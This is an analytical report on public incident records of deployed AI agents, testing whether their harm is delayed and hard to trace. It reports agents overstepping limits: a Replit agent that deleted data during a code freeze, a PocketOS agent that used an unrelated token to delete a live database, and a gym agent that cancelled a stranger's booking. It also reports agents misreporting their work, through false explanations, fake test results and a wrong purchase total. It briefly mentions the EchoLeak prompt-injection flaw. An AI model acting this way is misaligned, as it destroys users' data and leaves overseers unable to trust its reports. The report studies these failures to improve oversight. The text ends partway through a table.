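# What incident reports on deployed AI agents show about delayed and hard-to-trace harm

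## The claim that agents cause later and less traceable harm, and how to measure it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a user's goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, such as a file system, a web browser, a company's billing software or a payment card. Since 2024, agents have bought things nobody ordered and published insecure code. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which an agent deleted the live database of a company founder who was using the coding service Replit.

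Before most of these events, researchers had warned that harm from agents would tend to appear late and be hard to trace. A deleted database does not fit this warning well, because the data are gone at once. To check the warning against the wider record, we need to define an agent, state the warning precisely, and decide how to measure the delay.

### Agents, chatbots and ordinary software

A chatbot produces text, which a person reads before deciding whether to act. Ordinary software often acts without a person checking first, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. An agent also acts without that check, and it works out the steps itself. For example, if a manager asks a chatbot how to stop customers from cancelling, it returns a few paragraphs of advice. A conventional billing program cannot process the request. An agent with access to the billing program can lower the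 prices that evening.

These are differences of degree. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* (2026) defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy". Most products have some autonomy but not full autonomy. The same coding assistant may suggest one line and wait for the programmer to accept it or, with wider permissions, edit forty files, run the tests and publish the result.

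Wang and colleagues sort incidents into a low and a high band by the system's autonomy, which is how much it does between one point of human involvement and the next. In the low band, a person took part in each contribution the system made. In the high band, the system led, and the person only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. Whoever deploys the system sets its autonomy, so the same model can appear in both bands.

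An incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how public databases differ in what they include. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from contributors, includes alleged harm and "near harm". The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which sorts news reports automatically, has a separate category of hazards for events that could plausibly have led to harm. Delay can be measured only for realised harm, a consequence that a real person or organisation suffered, because a near miss has no moment at which harm took effect.

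### What Chan and colleagues expected in 2023

The warning goes back to Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who wrote when agents built on language models had only begun to reach the public. They declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. They named four features instead, and the more of these a system has, especially in combination, the more agentic it is:

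- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict over a long horizon.

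The paper's example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system is given the topic and does the searching itself, without the user specifying which papers are relevant. The paper uses "autonomy" to mean something close to directness of impact, which is not enough for agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product in front of them.

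They expected these features to cause two overlapping kinds of harm. A systemic harm is "pervasively embedded in society", and a delayed harm is one "whose cause has a non-immediate impact". Both can come from systems that make only low-stakes decisions. Each decision looks too small to matter, so nobody objects, but the combined effect is large and hard to undo. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States.

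Harm from agents is hard to trace because agents plan and users underspecify tasks. If a system pursues a plan over many decisions, examining one decision probably won't explain the plan. And because the user never said how to do the task, an investigator has no step-by-step instructions to compare with what happened. Chan and colleagues borrow here from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation between parties with different information and incentives. They insist that none of this moves moral responsibility from people to the software.

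This was a forecast, and its evidence came mostly from systems that were not agents in today's sense. The paper acknowledges that many of the harms it lists come from algorithms that were not trained to act over long horizons. It also grants that automated decision-making, the older practice of using algorithms to decide matters such as credit or benefits, can often show similar "diffuse and long-term harms". Since delayed harm is not unique to agents, the claim has to be that agency adds to the delay.

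It is also not obvious that all four features have that effect. Directness of impact removes a delay, because bad advice from a chatbot does nothing until somebody follows it, which may take weeks, while an agent's bad decision can take effect immediately. But the person who would have followed the advice might also have spotted the mistake. Removing that person should make harm arrive sooner and go unnoticed for longer, two effects that a single word such as "delayed" does not distinguish.

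### Three readings of the record

Anyone who now looks at the incident reports can read them in at least three ways.

On the agency reading, the features that make a system an agent also delay harm and make it harder to trace. An early error can stay in a file or a setting until something else uses it, and by then many more steps have obscured it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a harmful action that comes after 30 reasoning steps and 12 tool calls. A developer supplied the model, an operator configured it, a user typed the request and outside tools returned results, and none of these is obviously responsible. Explaining any one step requires a causal analysis of everything before it, which methods that inspect single components of a model cannot provide.

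Harm is harder to trace when more agents are involved. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that "resist clean attribution". Some harm may involve no faulty step at all. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that harms that accumulate gradually across interactions stay invisible unless someone can trace causes across the whole series. If agency itself delays harm, careful operators can shorten the delays, but not to the level of simpler systems.

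Someone who favours the visibility reading can accept most of that in theory but deny that the incident record supports it. Public databases are subject to a reporting filter, meaning that some kinds of harm are recorded more often than others. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six stages. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Biases at these stages multiply. In a hypothetical case where a slow harm was half as likely as a sudden one to pass each stage, it would enter the database one sixty-fourth as often.

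Harms are more easily reported when they are acute, dramatic and plainly caused by an AI system, and when the victims are articulate English speakers. Slow, diffuse harms often go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No claimant has the money to pursue a case, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

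The way databases define an incident strengthens the effect. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that both databases they used define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be "sudden". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise states that growing dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report.

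On one reading, chatbots cause the harm that is late and hard to trace, while agents cause the sort of damage that people can see and report. An agent that empties a mailbox produces an event with a date, an owner and a named product, whereas a teenager who comes to depend on a chatbot over a year produces none of these until something terrible happens. Security research supports the traceability half of this argument. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent is not inherently more anonymous than a person. Agents use the same kinds of account and network as people and leave similar traces, and human attackers pose the same problem of identification.

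The weakness of the visibility reading is that the filter also removes slow harm done by agents. We would expect a public record full of quick, obvious agent failures whether agents caused little slow harm or a great deal of it. The filter is therefore a reason to distrust the record, but a much weaker reason to believe that agents do no slow harm.

The configuration reading attributes the harm mainly to the choices of the people who set the system up. Wang and colleagues make the best case for it. They found 12 kinds of failure in 695 incidents, all of which occurred at both low and high autonomy, and they conclude that the form a failure took depended less often on the model's competence than on how it was deployed. The important factors were how much the agent completed between points of human involvement, whether any such point came before the step that did the damage, and whether anyone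 could undo the result. Two companies might use the same pricing agent in different ways. In one, the agent drafts a change, a manager approves it, and the software stores both the draft and the approval. In the other, the agent applies the change and stores nothing. If both agents make the same mistake, the first company can find it in an afternoon because it has a record of the change.

Records matter as much as approvals for tracing harm. An activity log records an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their results as it runs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need these logs, along with documentation of the system and details of its tools, to find out why an agent did what it did, and that public incident databases contain almost none of this information. Alan Chan was also the first author of the 2023 warning. The two positions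 are compatible, because a system that is hard to trace by nature can still become much easier to trace with a good log.

That compatibility makes the agency and configuration readings hard to separate, because autonomy is itself a setting. Wang and colleagues would count a longer gap between human checks as a configuration, while Chan and colleagues would count it as more agency. The useful test is to hold autonomy fixed and vary the other settings. If the failures of agents with full logs and sensible checkpoints still take longer to trace than those of ordinary software with equally good records, agency explains the delay, but if the gap closes, the setup explains it. The visibility reading needs a different test, using sources that record events whether or not anyone finds them newsworthy, such as the change history of a code base or the complete operating records of one agent. If agents'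 failures take no longer to surface there than comparable failures of other software, that would support the visibility reading.

### A clock for delayed harm

All three readings use "late" loosely. An incident has four dates that matter, and the intervals between them can have quite different causes. Let t0 be the harmful act, t1 the moment the harm takes effect, t2 the moment someone notices it, and t3 the moment someone identifies the cause. Then:

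- action delay = t1 − t0
- detection delay = t2 − t1
- attribution delay = t3 − t2

The three add up to t3 − t0, the whole time from act to explanation.

In an invented example, a wholesaler lets an agent manage its prices, and on 1 March the agent changes a discount rule it should have left alone.

| Time | Event | Date | Delay since the previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | The agent changes the rule | 1 March | |
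| t1 | The first wrong invoice goes out | 4 March | 3 days (action) |
| t2 | An accountant notices | 25 March | 21 days (detection) |
| t3 | The company traces the error to the change | 8 April | 14 days (attribution) |

The 38-day total has three parts. Three days come from the billing schedule, and an employee who made the same edit on the same morning would have caused the same three-day delay. The 21 days depend on how often anyone checks invoices, and the 14 days depend on whether the change left a trace that the company could find. The total alone doesn't show that an agent was worse than a careless clerk, because that comparison also requires the clerk's figures.

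The harm in the example also repeats, so each day of detection delay adds that day's invoices to the loss. Each day of attribution delay does too if the company cannot stop the errors without knowing their source. When the damage consists of many small acts, as in the harms that Chan and colleagues had in mind, t0 has no natural date. The simplest convention is to set t0 at the earliest contributing act, though this makes slow accumulation look like a long delay.

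Detection can come before the effect. If the accountant had looked at the discount table on 2 March, t2 would have come two days before the first wrong invoice was due, giving a detection delay of minus two days. If the company had then restored the rule in time, t1 would never have happened and the event would have been a near miss. A fair comparison between systems has to include near misses, because when a deployment catches most errors early, only its worst ones appear in the record of realised harm.

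Attribution can mean identifying which system did it, what caused the system to do it, or who is responsible, and each can have a different date. Unless a source distinguishes them, t3 means the date the cause was identified. In the wholesaler's case, a log might show both the system and the cause on 8 April, while the company, the software vendor and the employee who granted the permissions might argue for months over who repays the customers.

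Identifying the AI system behind an attack can take evidence from two organisations. Chocron and colleagues give the example of the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in an evaluation of its own. Hugging Face had the traffic data and OpenAI had the account records, but neither was enough alone. No one connected the attack with the agent behind it until the two investigations were brought together.

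The cause of an incident can remain unknown long after the system responsible has been identified. Ezell and colleagues divide causes into system factors such as training and design, contextual factors such as the wording of the task or the tools available, and the agent's own errors in handling the task. They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The faulty product was known, and Microsoft fixed it, but the public advisories didn't show whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

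A long delay in detecting harm can also make it impossible to trace, because vendors do not keep logs forever. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for detected violations of its policies. Suppose the wholesaler kept no log of its own and relied on a vendor with that rule. The entry for 1 March would have been 24 days old and still available when the accountant noticed on 25 March, but by 8 April it would have been 38 days old and already deleted.

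### How many of the dates anyone knows

Real incident reports rarely give all four dates. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents of all kinds from three public databases and could establish when the harm began for 4,276 of them, fewer than half. For incidents with both a known start of harm and a date listed in the database, the listed date was a median of 117 days later, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 5 to 485 days.

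The 117 days include more than the detection delay. The interval starts near t1 and ends with an entry in a database, so it also includes the time that victims took to speak up and that journalists and editors took to publish. It is probably a little too long, because when the researchers knew only the month or year of a start, they used the first day of that period. The figure covers all kinds of AI systems, with no separate figure for agents.

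Recent deployment also biases comparisons with older systems. An agent that went into service six months ago cannot yet have produced a failure that took two years to notice, so its known failures are all ones that surfaced quickly. A comparison with a ten-year-old scoring algorithm will therefore make the agent's failures look quicker to surface and easier to trace, simply because the agent is newer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows a partial remedy from epidemiology called nowcasting. Analysts estimate from past cases how long reports usually take to arrive, then use that distribution to estimate how many recent events have not yet been reported. The method assumes that future reports will lag about as much as past ones did. That assumption is doubtful for agents, because whether their failures take longer to surface is the question in dispute.

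## Coding agents that deleted data

The date of an agent failure is easiest to find when the agent deleted a database, because the owner usually needs the data that same day. In two cases, both the user and a company involved gave accounts: the Replit deletion of July 2025 and the April 2026 deletion at PocketOS, a small firm that sells software to car rental companies. The other cases here each rest on one user's report.

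### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he was building an app around a database of business contacts on Replit, a company that provides a coding agent and hosts the apps it builds. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and let the agent write the code, a practice known as vibe coding. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025), the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

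Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody may change the software. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and the agent's instruction file in the project forbade any more changes without explicit permission. Nothing in Replit's software enforced these instructions, and SaaStr wrote that the platform's design made a true freeze impossible.

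During the freeze the agent ran a command that brings a database's structure into line with the code, and records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies disappeared. The app's development and live versions shared one database, so development work could destroy live data. SaaStr admits it had never considered this possibility. Lemkin's posts of 18 July, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces, say the previous day's work ended with the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts the discovery on the ninth day of the project, so Lemkin probably found the loss within a day.

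The agent then gave him a series of unreliable explanations. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes them from his screenshots. The agent first said that the database appeared empty and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data", without mentioning its own command. It then said it had run the command without permission because it "panicked" at empty query results. Finally, it said he could not undo the deletion because it had destroyed every earlier version and Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases.

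The last statement was false. Lemkin used the rollback and recovered the data, on the same day according to the dates on his posts, or the next day according to 80 Level. The Stack pointed out that Replit had explained in its quick-start guide that a rollback also reverses changes to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. If so, the false answer can be explained without a motive, because a language model can make confident claims about documentation it hasn't seen.

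The agent's admission that it deleted the database is also doubtful. The agent said that the queries had returned no data before it ran the command, and that the database tool had detected no changes to make. If both details are right, something else may have emptied the database. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, but he also promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened, NDTV (2025) reported. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's admission.

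LatestLY reports that the agent also invented 4,000 users and gave false test results. Made-up records can be harder to notice than missing ones because the table looks complete.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had an agent doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. The agent belonged to the programming tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud company Railway. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gave this sequence:

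1. The agent met a mismatch of credentials and set about fixing it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway.
2. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.
3. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes.
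4. The agent sent a single deletion request. The volume held the live database.
5. Railway's system carried out the request at once, and the backups on the same volume went with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, car rental firms had no record of the customers at their counters, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

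News reports often say the outage lasted 30 hours. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, during which Railway had been unable to tell him whether it could recover anything. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with gaps. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Cooper made contact on Sunday and that both men say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Leib calls that Sunday the day after the deletion, but Crane's post and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) both place the deletion on Friday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Monday, 27 April, perhaps because of a time zone difference.

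The reports also differ on how much data was recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* records "significant data loss", which was a fair description on Saturday. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer had "all their data" again, and Crane also announced that Railway had recovered it. Railway keeps a second set of backups at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. The data therefore survived, and the lasting harm was a weekend of disruption and the work of cleaning up accounts afterwards.

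Crane asked the agent why it did this and published its answer as a written confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, did not check, and broke every rule it had. This text spread faster than any other part of the story, but it is weak evidence of the cause. One rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands, which manage versions of code, but the deletion was a request to a hosting company. (Crane's rules file did contain a wider ban on destructive commands, according to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*.) ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether the answer came from the original session or from a new one in which a model was only interpreting what had happened. Even in the original session, a model that receives an angry question about a deletion will tend to produce a plausible apology. The deletion request and the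 session log are better evidence because they show which command the agent sent and which token it used.

### Five cases with less evidence

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, described in early 2026 how he lost the site's live database. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers according to a written description. Terraform's record of what already existed was on his old computer, so the agent first created duplicates. While removing them, it used an old copy of that record, which listed the live site, and ran the command that destroys everything listed. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a surviving copy and restored it about a day later. Grigorev mostly blamed himself for letting the agent run such commands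 without review.

In late 2025 a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, reported on Reddit that its agent had wiped a whole drive after he asked it to clear one project's cache. He had switched on a mode that let the agent run commands without asking first. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov wrote that he had asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to tidy his wife's desktop and had allowed it to delete temporary files. It deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs, then told him about the mistake. He recovered the photographs because Apple's cloud service keeps deleted files for 30 days.

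The technology press reported two more cases. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the event as alleged. At that speed, the agent would have removed more than 450 files a second, so a user who reacted after ten seconds would still have lost thousands. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

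All five accounts come from the users who lost the files. No independent party has checked the instructions they gave, and people who are upset about lost work may leave out a permission they granted earlier. That is no reason to think the accounts were invented, and Grigorev's is detailed and unflattering to himself.

### The deletions on the clock

| Case | Action delay | Detection delay | Attribution delay | Who confirms it |
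|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Seconds, according to the agent | Probably under a day | Same conversation | User and Replit |
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Under 10 minutes | Under about 30 hours | User and Railway |
| DataTalks.Club | Minutes at most | Same night | Same night | User |
| Antigravity drive | Almost none | Same session | Same session | User |
| Cowork photographs | Almost none | Same session | Same session | User |
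| 48,000 files | Under 2 minutes | Unclear | Unclear, but the agent admitted it | User |
| Professor's notes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but the agent admitted it | User |

The 30-hour figure for PocketOS is an upper limit. Crane had identified the command by the time he wrote his post, and he probably knew much sooner.

In these incidents, the harm took effect within minutes, and the owners soon noticed it and knew which agent had caused it. This appears to contradict Chan and colleagues, who warned that agents would cause delayed harm that is hard to trace. But each part of the pattern has another explanation, which limits how far it applies to agents in general.

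The action delay is short because a deletion takes effect when the computer carries it out, whoever gave the order. A provider can lengthen the delay on purpose. Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but it gave no such period when a program sent the same order directly. It has since applied the 48 hours to both. Had that rule been in force in April, Crane would have noticed within ten minutes and cancelled the order, and the incident would have been a near miss. A long action delay helps when somebody is likely to notice the problem before the delay ends, so delayed harm is not always worse than immediate harm.

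People detected these deletions quickly because they needed the data. Car rental firms consult their bookings all day, and Lemkin was working on his app when the records vanished. If an agent deleted an archive that nobody opens until the annual audit, the action delay would be the same, but the detection delay would be months. In the Cowork case, a delay that long would have made the loss permanent, because the photographs could not be recovered after 30 days. Deletions that nobody notices also go unreported, so the public cases are necessarily ones that somebody found, mostly soon after the data was deleted.

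It was obvious to Crane that the agent had caused the deletion because he was in the middle of a session with it on his own machine. It was much less obvious to the provider, Railway. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system handled the request as it would have handled one from a person typing a command or from an automatic script. The request carried Crane's token. If several employees and scripts at PocketOS had used that token, Railway's record of the deletion alone would probably not have shown that an agent was behind it.

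Some of the causes had also been in place long before the agent acted. Crane had stored a token with too much authority in a file. PocketOS's everyday backups were on the same volume as the data they were meant to protect, and Lemkin's test and live versions had shared a database from the start. People had made or accepted these choices without noticing the danger. If t0 were the day Crane stored the token, the action delay would be far longer than nine seconds. It would then measure how long a setup mistake can go unnoticed, which is also a problem with ordinary software.

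In both well-documented cases, the owner took longer to learn whether the data still existed than to learn what had deleted it. PocketOS waited about two days. Lemkin's wait was shorter, but the agent's false statement about rollback nearly persuaded him to give up. None of the three delays includes this period, though most of the damage to PocketOS's customers occurred during it.

### Who or what was to blame

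The parties to the PocketOS case blamed one another, and each had a reasonable point.

Crane blamed the two vendors. He had paid for what he considered the best model on the market and given it explicit safety rules, and Cursor advertised protections against destructive commands. He argued that a rule in a prompt is only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the systems an agent can reach. He left the question of the model's own responsibility for a later article. In the days after the deletion, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in it.

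The internet mostly sided against Crane, according to Baba Aissa's *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026). In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum, one customer remarked that users would be fine if they did not leave such a key in a random file. American Legal Blogger's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) faults whoever set up Cursor for not requiring a person to approve irreversible commands. Crane answered that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it.

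Railway accepted part of the blame. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed every action, but he acknowledged that it had used an old route without the delay on deletions. Crane complained that every token had full authority. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project or environment, but that the page's design led customers to choose the broadest. This only partly answers Crane, because he wanted a token that could only edit domains, and Railway's narrower tokens mainly restrict where the holder can act. Railway had a better defence for the missing confirmation, since automatic scripts depend on commands running immediately and an agent that can send a deletion request can usually send a confirmation too. Crane had foreseen that an agent might confirm its own request, and he asked for a confirmation that it could not complete,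 such as a text message to the owner.

Replit's case led to a milder version of the same argument. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating test databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr admitted its own mistake about the shared database. The Stack thought Lemkin had mostly failed to read the manual, and doubted that a project a few days old counted as a production system.

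ServiceNow concludes that the surrounding architecture failed in the PocketOS incident and the model did not. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The conclusion still has considerable merit, because a delay on deletion or a token limited to managing domains would have prevented the loss whatever the agent attempted. It is also consistent with the configuration reading.

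The model's behavior also contributed to the deletion. Nobody asked the agent to delete anything or to look for a credential. A conventional script with a wrong password would have stopped with an error message, leaving the token unused in its file. The agent instead looked for another way to finish its task, which made an old mistake in the setup dangerous. This is an example of what Chan and colleagues called underspecification. The companies' repairs are poor evidence of the main cause, because Railway can change its deletion rule in a week but cannot retrain Anthropic's model.

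The deletion happened once, with all the factors present, so a case report cannot show how much each one contributed. Measuring that requires repeating the task with one condition changed at a time, as researchers have since done with a reconstruction of the Replit incident. Lemkin never published his full prompts or the whole sequence of events, so parts of any reconstruction are guesses.

Incident reports also cannot show how often agents delete data, however many there are. We would need to know how many sessions ended without a deletion and, for comparison, how often people with the same permissions make the same mistake. Human employees have deleted live databases too, and Lemkin recalled that in 2005 his own technical chief's first rule was never to touch a live database.

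## Agents that bought, paid, emailed or booked without being asked

Browsing agents and personal assistants log in to their users' existing accounts and pay with their saved cards, so they look like ordinary customers to a shop or a gym. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, the user learned of an unwanted purchase, deletion, payment or cancellation within minutes or on the same day. Those delays are about as short as those for deleted databases. But one of the four agents also harmed a stranger, who may never have found out.

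### A dozen eggs for $31

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, was testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and logged it in to his grocery delivery services so it could search them. In his account, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he admits he did not think about the credit cards saved there.

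Operator found eggs for $5.99, but the site had a minimum order of $20. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to the delivery service Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app sent him an alert. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip and four fees brought the bill to $31.43.

Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. Fowler first learned of the purchase from the alert, and the card charge was more accurate than Operator's report. In the same week, Operator had told him about an internet plan for $13 a month. The plan was actually $13 cheaper than his current one, and Operator had missed the minus sign on the web page. Operator had only suggested the plan, so Fowler could look at the page and catch the error, but it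 bought the eggs without giving him a chance to check.

OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This suggests that other users had the same problem, though OpenAI gave no number. Fowler knew at once which system had spent his money, but when he wrote his article nobody had explained why the safeguard failed. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, OpenAI now makes the same promise about purchases for ChatGPT's agent mode, and says the agent will also ask permission before sending an email and will refuse bank transfers.

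### Two agents that lost information they needed

In February 2026, two agents failed within about a day of each other for related reasons. Both ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a person's email, calendar, payment services and other accounts.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta who researches how to keep AI systems to their users' intentions, first tried the OpenClaw agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) quotes her as saying that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction: when a session grows too long for the model to process at once, the program replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. The shorter version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began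 clearing the inbox.

Yue saw the commands on her phone as the agent ran them. In the screenshot she posted, she asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, then tells it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but the commands continue. She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and shut the agent down. Wang and colleagues report an irreversible loss of more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. One command in the screenshot moves messages to the trash, where email services usually keep them for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover some.

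Meta's safety director knew part of the cause almost immediately. She had beforehand removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as still unsure whether she had missed one.

The other agent, Lobstar Wilde, traded cryptocurrency. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it, gave it a wallet holding $50,000 and told it to make $1 million. Strangers created a digital token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. The agent had been sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help on X. On 22 February a user asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him its entire holding of the token, worth about $441,000, as SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports.

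An earlier session had crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash stopped the program from saving what the agent had learned in that conversation. After the restart, the agent still had its notes and its habit of giving tokens away, but no record that it already owned 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth for the man with the sick uncle. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Pash (writing as pashpashpash), explains that the agent checked its balance after this purchase instead of before. It mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them.

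The agent announced the loss on X the same day, in a post that ForkLog reproduces, so Pash did not have to discover it himself. The size of the loss is uncertain. The agent put it at a quarter of a million dollars, but the recipient, who sold everything within about 15 minutes, got only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and by the end of the weekend trading fees and new interest had reportedly brought the wallet back above $300,000. Pash had allowed the agent to send tokens to strangers, so only the amount was unauthorised. A limit on the size of each transfer would have prevented the loss.

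The two failures give some support to the agency reading, in which an early error stays hidden until a later step depends on it. Neither user got a warning when the information disappeared, and each learned of the loss from the damage. Setting t0 at the moment the information was lost makes both action delays longer, though probably by minutes or hours rather than months.

A database entry can also misstate the cause. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request, but by Pash's account the agent understood the request and was wrong about its own balance.

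### The gym waitlist

In early 2026, Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products, set up OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to book popular classes at his gym in Melbourne. Within minutes the agent reported that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that the agent tested whether it could cancel other people's places by cancelling the place of the person who was first. The cancellation went through, and the agent told Bird that he had moved from fourth to third. Information Age reports that when he asked it to reverse the change, it answered, "I can't add them back".

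The booking software made this possible because it did not check whether the person cancelling a place was the one who held it. Bird's request also contributed, since nobody can jump to the top of a waitlist without pushing others down. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on computer security, fairly says that the agent achieved what Bird had asked for in a way he had not explicitly approved and that it could not undo.

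Almost all the evidence comes from Bird and his agent's messages, and many readers doubted him because his employer sells AI. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, thought the event quite possible, though he said the newest models usually refuse to do such things.

Bird was open about an embarrassing episode, publishing the story months before the newspapers found it. In this first account, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, he writes that the agent "could cancel other members' reservations". But he presents this as a flaw the agent had found, and does not mention that anyone had lost a place. That detail became public in August, when ABC News reported the case.

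The delay also led two databases to list the same event under different dates. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates it to 30 April 2026. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) is dated 10 August, 102 days later, when news coverage began. Such errors are common. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 records of agent incidents against the most detailed sources they could find and had to correct 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name.

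### What alerts and receipts can catch

The gym case needs two rows on the clock, because the user and the person harmed were in such different positions.

| Person | What they had asked for | How they found out | Action delay | Detection delay | Attribution delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
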